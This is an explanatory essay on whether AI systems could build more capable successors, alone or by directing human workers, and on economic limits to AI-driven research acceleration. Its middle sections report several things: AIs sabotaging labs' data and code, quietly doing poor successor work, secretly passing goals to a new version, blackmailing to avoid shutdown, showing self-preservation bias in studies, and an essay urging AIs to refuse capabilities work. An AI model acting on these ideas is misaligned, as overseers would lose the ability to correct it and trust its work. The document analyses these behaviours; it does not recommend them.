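Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This seems to conflict with the two failed papers, but the tasks were very different. An agent with a good metric and a new result every half hour can recover from a poor first idea. The agents studying personas and tables had no such metric, and one bad decision could ruin the whole project.

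Another trial came close to having an AI build its successor. Chen and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. This shows that a somewhat weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 improved the stronger model's behaviour rather than its capability, and people had again decided what counted as better.

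### Where better judgement could come from

*Research taste* is the ability to guess which ideas are worth trying before there is evidence on them. The online essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that taste is hard to automate because nobody really knows how to train a model for it. It recommends combining people and AI so that each does what it is better at and researchers get results sooner.

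At least part of taste may be trainable, though. Chen and colleagues propose models that predict whether an experiment will work. These models could be trained on the outcomes of past experiments, and a large AI company has plenty of those, including failures it never published. Such a model would probably be best at judging ideas that resemble earlier ones. It would have few past examples to learn from when judging the kind of unusual idea that opens a new line of research.

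An AI system could also pay experts for their judgement. Under delegated management, it could ask the company's senior researchers to rank its proposals and review its results. A system that hired people independently would first have to find suitable experts. It could judge candidates by their past work, as investors who know little biology do when choosing which drug companies to fund.

The system would still have to act sensibly on the advice, and it might fail to, as the agents that favored the most lenient reviewer did. Two experts may disagree about whether a result is real, and the more encouraging one may want the project to continue. The system could reduce this risk by agreeing on a test before the work started and paying a third person to run it. If the experts chose the direction, designed the test and judged the outcome, the system could well end up with a better AI, but it would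 have added mostly money and administration.

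## Whether a system would have reason to build a more capable successor

An AI system that could run a good research project might still have no reason to start one. Many people assume that it would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, states that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will". But a system with goals of its own also has a reason to protect those goals, which a successor might not share. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares the choice to a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill your loved ones, which few people would accept.

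### The case against building one

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Salib argues that capable systems would often decline to improve themselves, for the same reasons people fear AI. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" only to describe how a system would act, so the argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings.

He borrows three premises from the usual case that AI is dangerous. First, a system's ability doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable one could pursue almost anything. Second, most goals give a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both make success more likely. Third, nobody knows how to align a powerful system reliably. If these premises apply to people who build an AI, they apply equally to an AI that builds a successor.

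Suppose developers trained a system, AI1, with a formula that rewarded it for making paper clips. AI1 could train a better system, AI2, with a copy of that formula. But if the formula counts only the clips a system makes itself, AI2 would get no credit for AI1's clips, and the two would compete for metal.

AI1 could instead tie both systems to a single shared formula. Salib argues that this would fail too, because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. For example, AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while AI2 might discover that casting them is faster and learn to value casting. AI2 would make more clips but fail by the standard of AI1's own goal.

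This happens in practice. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. AI1 also can't look up its real goal and copy it into a successor, because the goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret.

Salib expects a system to recognise this danger before it can do anything about it. Most people can understand the risk from AI, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment, so he thinks AI will acquire the three abilities in that order. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until someone solves alignment, "at least if AIs have their way". He notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risk. But a system might explain the risk without acting on it, as many people who understand it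 work on AI anyway.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion earlier using an economic model in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. In the model, a creator loses control of a new system if that system has different interests, becomes stronger than the creator, and wants more resources than the creator and all weaker agents have combined. An AI that makes paper clips would therefore never switch on a second AI designed to accumulate power.

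In the model, an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with narrow goals. A system that hired human specialists would avoid this problem, but would have to trust them.

### What it would cost to refuse

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum essay, goes further, claiming that no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals. This is too strong, because people often take a risk when the alternative is bad enough, and a system could do the same.

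Suppose a system can achieve one unit of its goal if it carries on as it is. A successor that shared the goal would achieve *k* units, and one that didn't would achieve none. If the chance of success in passing on the goal is *p*, building the successor is worthwhile when

*p* × *k* > 1

If the successor would be ten times as effective, the system needs only a 10% chance that it will share the goal. Now add a chance *r* that people or a rival system will replace the original anyway, after which it achieves nothing. The condition becomes

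*p* × *k* > 1 − *r*

If *r* is 90%, a chance of just over 1% is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that Salib's argument works best for a system that is secure and already doing well by its own standards. AI companies regularly retire their models, so few systems are in that position.

Salib mentions the prospect of being replaced as a reason for AI systems to obstruct people's research. It could equally be a reason for a system to build its own successor first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that a self-preserving AI might act urgently if it knew a new version was coming, even without being sure its plan would work.

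Competition between AI systems creates similar pressure. A commenter on the online essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that a system might expect another company's AI to do the work if it refused. Salib responds to this kind of worry by arguing that AI systems may cooperate better than people do. They could show one another their code, or reason that an exact copy would make the same choice, and at first there might be very few systems that need to cooperate.

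He also suggests that the situation may be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes agreement easier. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a disagreement at an AI safety event in October 2026 about whether the race between companies and countries is a prisoner's dilemma.

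Even in a stag hunt, where each system prefers to hold back if the others do, one exception could be enough to produce a successor. If 99 of 100 capable systems held back, the successor would come from the one that cared least about its goals or most underestimated the risk. The others would have to stop both that system and human researchers. Salib imagines AI systems corrupting research teams' data and adding bugs to their code. To halt progress, they would have to do this undetected at every capable laboratory in the world, which seems unlikely.

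### Gaining ability without new goals

A system can do more by running faster or in more copies, and neither requires it to train a model with new goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but objects that a system might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that thinking much faster could change its priorities. The first objection seems weak, since a system with money can rent chips.

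His objection to copies is better. If a system values only the metal it bends itself, a copy of it is a competitor. But the objection doesn't apply to a system whose goal is a finished report, because it doesn't matter which copy writes the report.

Tools and human workers can also extend what a system can do. If a system can pay 20 good engineers to work on its goal directly, it may not need a successor. It would still have to manage employees whose interests differed from its own, but none of them would be vastly more capable than the system itself.

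Some improvements to the model itself might also preserve its goals. Another commenter on the "refuse" essay guesses that a system as good at research as the best people could make such improvements fairly easily. It could choose its own training material and grow in steps it approved of, and the methods that produced it would probably produce similar systems again. This is speculative, and a fallible system could approve a step that changed its goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) notes that an earlier analysis of goal preservation assumed a perfect optimiser, and no real system is perfect.

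If a system did solve the problem of passing its goals on to a successor, people wouldn't necessarily be safer, because those goals might conflict with ours. For example, a system whose goal was to make paper clips could build a successor that was much better at making them.

Hired labour makes it harder for the system to control what its successor values. The experts who write training data and the engineer who runs the training all affect what the successor learns to value, and the system may not be able to check their work. A worker who objected could also change the data or tell someone about the project.

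### Building a successor because someone asked

The discussion above concerns a system acting on its own goals. When a company assigns an AI to improve its next model, the company supplies the goal. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. From that one prompt, the AI trained a small model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so it wasn't a successor, but the AI needed no motive beyond the request. Claude Sonnet 5 likewise worked on the behaviour of a slightly more capable model because researchers set it the task.

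Salib's argument therefore matters most for independent hiring, and even then only if no user has supplied the aim.

Caring about a task is also different from caring about survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that a chess program has reason to avoid being switched off during a game because it couldn't then win. That reason disappears when the game ends. By the same logic, a system has reason to hand its task over to a successor that would finish it better. Salib accepts that a system might gladly make way for a successor that shared its highest priorities.

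Under delegated management, the argument applies only if the system has goals that can override its assignment. The "refuse" essay urges AI systems to refuse such work, on the grounds that they are building their own replacements, which the company will then discard. It concedes that a company could keep retraining its models until one agreed.

Deliberately poor work would be much harder to detect than open refusal, because even honest research produces many failures and results that are hard to judge. A company should therefore worry more that its AI will quietly do a bad job of building a successor, or build one that suits the AI's own goals, than that it will refuse.

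The same concern gives a system a motive to influence its developers. They will build another model whatever it does, so the system can affect only what that model is like. One commenter on the essay suggests that a model facing replacement might secretly try to pass its goal to the next version.

Other commenters describe tabletop exercises in which people played AI systems. In one, the misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligences because they didn't think they could control them. In another, an AI would not improve its abilities until the company put people it trusted in charge. But human players made these decisions, so the games are very weak evidence about what a model would do.

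### How models respond to replacement

Experiments on real models have mostly tested whether they accept a successor, rather than whether they would build one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a summary of an Anthropic test in which a model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Models from every major developer in the test showed some willingness to take harmful actions. In some versions, a new AI system was due to take over, and models still resorted to blackmail at substantial rates even when they learned that their replacement shared their goals. This counts against the idea that a system would readily make way for a successor that shares its goals.

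Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,000 scenarios about replacing a system with a new one that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once in the role of the old system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system and installing the new one when it played the replacement.

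Of the 23 models, 13 reversed themselves in this way in more than 40% of scenarios. Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning, did so in 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. In the role of the old system, models often invented switching costs that they dismissed in the role of the replacement.

The instructions assigned each model a side, so some models may have argued for that side only because it was assigned to them. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices rather than motives, and that some models may have realised they were being tested. When they told one Qwen model to put the company's interests first, its rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3%. A deep attachment to survival would probably have been harder to change.

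The models were more willing to accept a replacement from their own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though the Claude model had stronger test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, so its willingness to be replaced may reflect deference more than good judgement. If the family preference is real, models may be less resistant to a new version in the same series, which is the kind of successor AI companies usually build.

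Whether a system sees a successor as a replacement may depend on what it considers itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify with their weights (parameters), their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. For each identity, they used 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" meant but expressed no wishes.

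Training models to identify with their weights made them 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace and delete those weights. But they approved a shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, compared with 18% when an unrelated system would. Models without this training approved it in 47% and 58% of cases, respectively. The training data defined a model with changed weights as a different individual, so a system with this identity would have reason to avoid retraining itself. A system that identified with its model family would not, because its successors would belong to that family.

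Hao and Ho also gave models control over a successor. Models that identified with something that can exist in several places at once, such as a goal or a set of weights, tended to choose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. This experiment is the closest of these to Salib's question, and its result goes against his prediction. But the researchers had trained the models to have these identities, and the models only chose between written options. The experiment shows that a small amount of training can create such a preference, but not how many commercial models have one.

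There is less evidence about whether goals survive repeated changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models revised their own prompts in 54 experiments, and honesty, clarity and curiosity remained common stated values throughout. But the experiments didn't test behaviour, which can change even if a model keeps describing itself as honest.

A system could also pass some of its preferences to a successor without deciding to, through the programs it writes. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) found that giving coding agents different value statements changed the size and complexity of their programs, which later versions inherited.

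## How much faster AI progress could go while people do part of the work

An AI system that used people to help build a successor would have to wait for them to do their part. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding and analysis and 20 on designing experiments and discussing results. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the 80 days become eight and the whole project takes 28. That is about 3.6 times as fast.

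Engineers use *Amdahl's law* to work out how much a computer program gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up *S* is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did its part instantly, people would still need their 20 days, so the project could never run more than five times as fast. Once AI is fairly quick, widening the range of work it can do helps more than making it quicker. Doing 80% of the work 100 times as fast makes the whole project 4.8 times as fast, while doing 90% of it only ten times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast.

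In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses similar arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can speed up and the rest can't, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. If that share had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimates imply a roughly 1.6-fold speedup, so much of it probably came from AI's help with work that people still led. Making 90% of the work go 1.7 times as fast would be enough to produce a speedup of that size.

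For a whole company, the limit also depends on what its staff can do. A company might have 80 engineers who write code and 20 researchers who decide what to test, with every experiment needing both. If AI takes over all the coding, the company can reach the fivefold limit only if the 80 engineers become as good as the researchers at deciding what to test. If they can't, the 20 researchers produce no more plans than before, and the company saves on salaries but doesn't speed up.

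### How rigidly the tasks fit together

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, a team that can produce code with almost no effort might run 100 variations of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like car engines without bodies. Between zero and one, adding more of the plentiful input raises output only up to a limit, and at one or above there is no limit.

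Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to the tasks that make up AI research. In his model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and the elasticity between tasks is σ, the most research that *L* people can support is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With an elasticity of zero and 80% of tasks automated, Tadepalli's model gives the same fivefold limit as Amdahl's law. With his main value of 0.61, the limit rises to about 62 times, but reaching it would take unlimited AI labour. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the model gives a little under ten times the research.

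Fivefold is therefore the limit only if more work on one task can't make up for less on another, and nobody has a good measurement of how far it can. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, and considers values from zero to 0.83.

### When the hardware is fixed

Research also needs compute for experiments. A *production function* is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. One that gives compute *C* and labour *N* equal shares is

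Output = (½C^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is one, this becomes the square root of *C* × *N*. Labour here means all the thinking and coding, whether people or AI systems do it. The table shows the factor by which output grows if labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
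| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest one can easily replace the other. Their estimate was 2.58, the value in the last row of the table.

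Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth of AI models. If an experiment must be nearly as large as a leading model to be informative, cheaper compute doesn't necessarily buy more experiments, because each experiment also gets bigger. When they counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same companies' spending therefore fits both the top and bottom rows of the table, and ten times the labour might multiply progress by 4.6 or have no effect.

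The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 annual observations, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if it were the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly distorted.

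Informal guesses fall between the extremes. According to the online comment *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. If the same proportion held at every scale, and doubling both labour and compute doubled output, ten times the labour with fixed compute would give about four times the output. The guess is weak evidence because it rests partly on poll questions, but it does address the relevant issue of how much research speed depends on compute.

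Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to run an experiment in which teams receive random amounts of labour and compute. They accept that this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

An AI system that extrapolated from small tests more reliably than people do could also get more useful experiments out of the same chips.

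### More copies but not more people

When copies of an AI do the research, an improvement to the AI can make each copy's work better. It can also let the same hardware run more copies, if the new model needs less computing power. When people do the research under an AI's direction, a better AI may help each person achieve more, but it doesn't increase the number of people available.

An AI company can use its revenue to hire. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at the leading developers has been growing two- to threefold a year. Growth that fast can't last long. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and doubling every year would bring it to 5.4 million in ten years. Good researchers are also scarce, so later recruits would tend to be less able than earlier ones, whereas every copy of a model is equally capable.

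A toy model makes the difference easier to see. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it adapts a standard economic model of how research produces new technology:

Growth rate of A = k × (L × m)^λ × A^(−β)

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *L* is the number of people doing research, and *m* is how many times more each person achieves under AI direction. The constant *k* sets the overall speed. If λ is below one, people partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, improvements get harder to find as AI gets better.

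Suppose λ and β both equal one, and *m* equals *A* until both reach 10, after which *m* stays at 10. This cap represents the most that a perfect manager can get from a person. Until *A* reaches 10, better direction exactly cancels the rising difficulty, so growth is steady. If *A* starts at one and doubles every year, it reaches 10 after about 3.3 years.

From that point, research gets harder but people don't get more productive. By the time *A* reaches 20, the growth rate has halved. AI keeps improving, but each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the one before: 1.4 years from 10 to 20, 2.9 from 20 to 40, and 5.8 from 40 to 80. To keep the growth rate steady, the number of people would have to double every time *A* did.

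If AI copies replace the people and their number rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate rises until *A* reaches 10. It then stays constant because the number of copies increases as fast as the difficulty. If the productivity of each copy also has no cap, the growth rate doubles whenever *A* doubles, and the result is an intelligence explosion in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

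The initial steady phase depends on the chosen values. With λ at one half, growth in the human version slows from the beginning and has halved by the time *A* reaches four. The later slowdown is more general and occurs whenever research keeps getting harder, the number of people is fixed, and there is a limit to how much direction can help them.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. Higher basic research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. For example, an AI manager would have this effect if it doubled every researcher's output but could not raise it further. Feedback can also become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, so the recent pace of improvement isn't a reliable sign of whether progress is self-amplifying.

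### When AI takes over more of the research

In practice, research would combine AI and human labour in changing proportions, but many economic models represent all research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that, in such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This seems wrong. Likewise, a weak AI may not match one strong researcher, however many copies are run.

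Tadepalli's model therefore separates *efficiency*, the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, both must improve quickly enough.

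He measures each by its *return*, the number of times it doubles for every doubling of research effort. For capability, he counts doublings of the limit that human-only tasks place on research. If the return is above one, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one needs.

There is no public list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

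The resulting return is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, just above one. Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than the range of tasks AI can do.

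However, the capability estimate may be too high, because time horizons are weak evidence of whether AI can decide what to study. If people still have to do that part of the work, the human-only share will stop shrinking. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training. A shortage of compute for either could prevent an explosion even if both returns were high.

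### Physical work under AI direction

AI could also direct the people who build data centres and make chips. One rough estimate is that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, perhaps within a few years. This could happen relatively soon because it requires better software but no new kinds of robot.

The estimate is the product of three gains. Better instructions would make each worker about twice as productive, better management would make organisations about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. Together these give a factor of 12, which is rounded down to ten.

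Some evidence supports the first two figures. In two studies of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above average produced 1.6 or 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Firms two standard deviations above average were between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The estimate assumes that an AI directing ordinary workers and firms could bring them up to about these levels.

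That is a large assumption. The best bricklayers are fast partly because of strength and years of practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't supply. The best firms may have better machines or locations as well as better managers. The gains from workers and firms probably also overlap, since a well-run firm is productive partly because its workers are. If the firms' threefold gain already includes all of the workers' gain, the total gain is sixfold. If office workers then refuse manual jobs, or there isn't enough equipment for them, the total is only threefold.

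There is also little evidence yet that AI can manage people this well, and Luna's record at Andon Market counts against it.

A tenfold gain also wouldn't necessarily speed up AI progress tenfold, because some delays don't depend on the workers. A construction crew with perfect instructions still has to wait for concrete to set, and a chip factory can't run faster than its machines. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

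Even the full tenfold gain would come only once, because people can work only so efficiently, a limit similar to the cap of 10 in the toy model. Further growth would depend on robots, which can help make more robots. The number of the world's robots most recently took six years to double. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to operate the robots, doubling might take about a year, though this too is a rough guess.

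### Whether the ideas run out

Thorstad gives a broader reason to expect progress to slow: researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In farming, research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

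An AI researcher might remember more than a person and learn faster, but it would be looking for the same undiscovered ideas. Thorstad argues that the difficulty of finding them comes from the problem, not from who is working on it. He adds that hardware will eventually reach physical limits, such as the size of an atom, and that more computing power tends to bring disappointing gains in performance. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power produced at best steady improvements.

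Progress can still accelerate despite diminishing returns if research effort grows fast enough, as Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, so keeping up the pace took about 18 times the effort, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. By Tadepalli's measure, the return was about five, far above the threshold of one. If more transistors had automatically meant proportionally more chip researchers, progress could have accelerated even as ideas became much harder to find.

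More transistors didn't give companies more researchers, because companies still had to hire people. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that depends on human labour than against one that can copy itself. Estimates of the return for software are also much closer to the threshold than the figure for chips. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models.

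Thorstad grants that general intelligence may be a coherent idea, which *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* disputes. His critics object that he has chosen a very demanding target, because he asks whether machines could improve themselves until they exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. A much smaller jump could still be dangerous if it happened too quickly for people to test the new systems. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI could improve enough in a short time to matter for safety.

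Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what is already known. Building one successor could be research of this kind. His argument from diminishing returns is much stronger against a long series of successors, each arriving sooner than the last, because even a small increase in difficulty at each step eventually adds up to a large one.

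### Whether feedback is strong enough yet

In September 2026, Cunningham and other economists studied whether better AI already speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. They conclude that this feedback is probably not yet strong enough for such *self-sustaining acceleration*, though it seems to be getting stronger.

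Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Historically, scores have risen by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency should have the same effect, so raising the score by one point takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15%.

The economists assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, which implies that 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. A one-point improvement must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to provide enough for the next one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

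The actual gain seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey about a different model, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower still, since staff tend to overestimate the gain and research also depends on compute, which doesn't become more productive when engineers do.

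At 9% a point, each improvement would lead to a second about 0.56 times as large, then a third about 0.32 times as large as the first, and so on. Together, these would still eventually give any outside increase in research effort about 2.3 times the effect it would have without feedback. But progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and compute.

The conclusion depends on the figures used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so the 9% gain would be more than enough. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is too little on either estimate.

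Research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster for the same rate of progress, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold should be higher.

Two of the economists, writing for METR in July 2026, called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They didn't think any of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

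The strength of feedback can also vary between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that when organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if none of its members is. Published methods and open-weight models spread improvements this way, so a system that hired people on its own might benefit from an acceleration it had done almost nothing to cause.

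Progress could also come in spurts. AI may be much better at tasks that can be tested quickly and reliably, such as making the programs that run on chips more efficient. If those programs already achieve half of what the hardware allows, they can at most double in speed. And if the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, making one almost free doesn't reduce the cost of the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model training well before others, so progress could be rapid for a while, then slow down while people work on whatever AI still can't do.

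## The argument that only a superintelligence could do this

According to the circularity objection, AI-directed human labour could never produce the first superintelligence, because only a superintelligence could direct people well enough.

### The objection as a list of premises

Written out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Large, well-funded organisations are already using human labour to try to build better AI.
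2. An AI system's use of human labour matters only if the system uses it better than those organisations do.
3. To use it better, the system must exceed those organisations at planning, management and research.
4. A system that exceeds the best human organisations in these ways is already a superintelligence.
5. Therefore, the use of human labour can't explain how the first superintelligence arises.

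This list is a reconstruction. A related argument appears in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (Fodor, 2018), which accuses Bostrom of circular reasoning about a *fast takeoff*, the idea that an AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or hours. Bostrom suggests that a new AI might start with very little data and then absorb a huge amount quickly. Fodor replies that this assumes somebody has already built a machine that needs only data to become superintelligent. The time that matters is how long it takes to get from one version of an AI to a better one, which a machine's reading speed doesn't measure. The objection about human labour is likewise that the explanation assumes the ability it was supposed to explain.

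But Fodor doesn't claim that only a superintelligence could use human labour, and premises 2 to 4 don't come from his essay. He mentions hired people mainly as a source of delay. He thinks a superintelligence would need to train its employees and use lawyers to obtain permits, write contracts and lobby governments, and that all this would take years or decades. When a reader raised Yudkowsky's story about proteins ordered by email, Fodor answered that an AI could overcome all such obstacles, but not in a matter of days.

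Premise 1 is plainly true. Premise 2 leaves out the possibility that the system works for one of those organisations. If an AI manager made Anthropic's researchers 5% more productive, it would make a difference without being better than Anthropic at anything.

Premise 4 is also doubtful, because AI companies regularly overtake one another. A company that releases the best model has temporarily got more out of its staff and hardware than its rivals, perhaps through luck or an earlier start, but this does not make its managers superintelligent. Bostrom's definition also requires superiority in nearly every field, not just AI research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that AI companies now concentrate on coding and AI research, and questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI took over that research. If the assumption is wrong,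 a system could be better than any company at building AI and still be a poor negotiator or a mediocre lawyer.

The objection also treats the necessary ability as all or nothing. A series of AIs could start at human level and end in a superintelligence, with each one only slightly better than the last. None of them would need to be a superintelligence to help build the next. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) describes technology in general this way, with people always using their newest tools, along with all the older ones, to make newer ones.

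The objection therefore fails as a general argument. A narrower version might still succeed if some part of the job, such as coordinating people, persuading them to take part or knowing what to build, required superhuman ability.

### Coordinating thousands of people

A frontier AI company employs thousands of people whose work fits together in ways that no single employee fully understands. The executives who coordinate them may be very able, but they are human, so the job doesn't take a superintelligence. They don't have to understand everything because they can delegate. A chief executive can leave the choice of training method to a research director, who can leave most of the experiments to team leaders.

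An AI system in the chief executive's job could rely on the same staff as a human chief executive. It could also take a much smaller job, such as managing one team or advising the research director. Then it wouldn't need to coordinate the whole company, and would only need to be good enough that the company did better with it than without it.

Current systems may fall short even of that. Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco store, lost track of its own staff handbook. But an ordinary shop manager would have done better, so this failure doesn't show that the job requires superintelligence.

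The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam goes further and argues that organisations are greater-than-human intelligences. His main example, in a 2010 essay that Vinding quotes at length, is the chip maker Intel. Large teams of people and computers design each new generation of Intel's microprocessors. The new chips help Intel design the next generation because they make the design computers faster. The computers can then run more sophisticated simulations, and the design software can take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip.

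If we count Intel as a superintelligence, the circularity objection doesn't rule out an artificial one. A superintelligence does have to exist first, but it can be an organisation of people and computers working together, and we already know how such organisations arise. An AI system with hired staff could be part of one.

Naam himself is more sceptical. He points out that Intel has superhuman abilities and uses its products to improve itself, yet its growth slowed as it got larger, as did Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate with George Dvorsky, he adds that being twice as smart as a human wouldn't let a machine make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replies that nobody expects infinite intelligence, only a rapid rise to a very high level.

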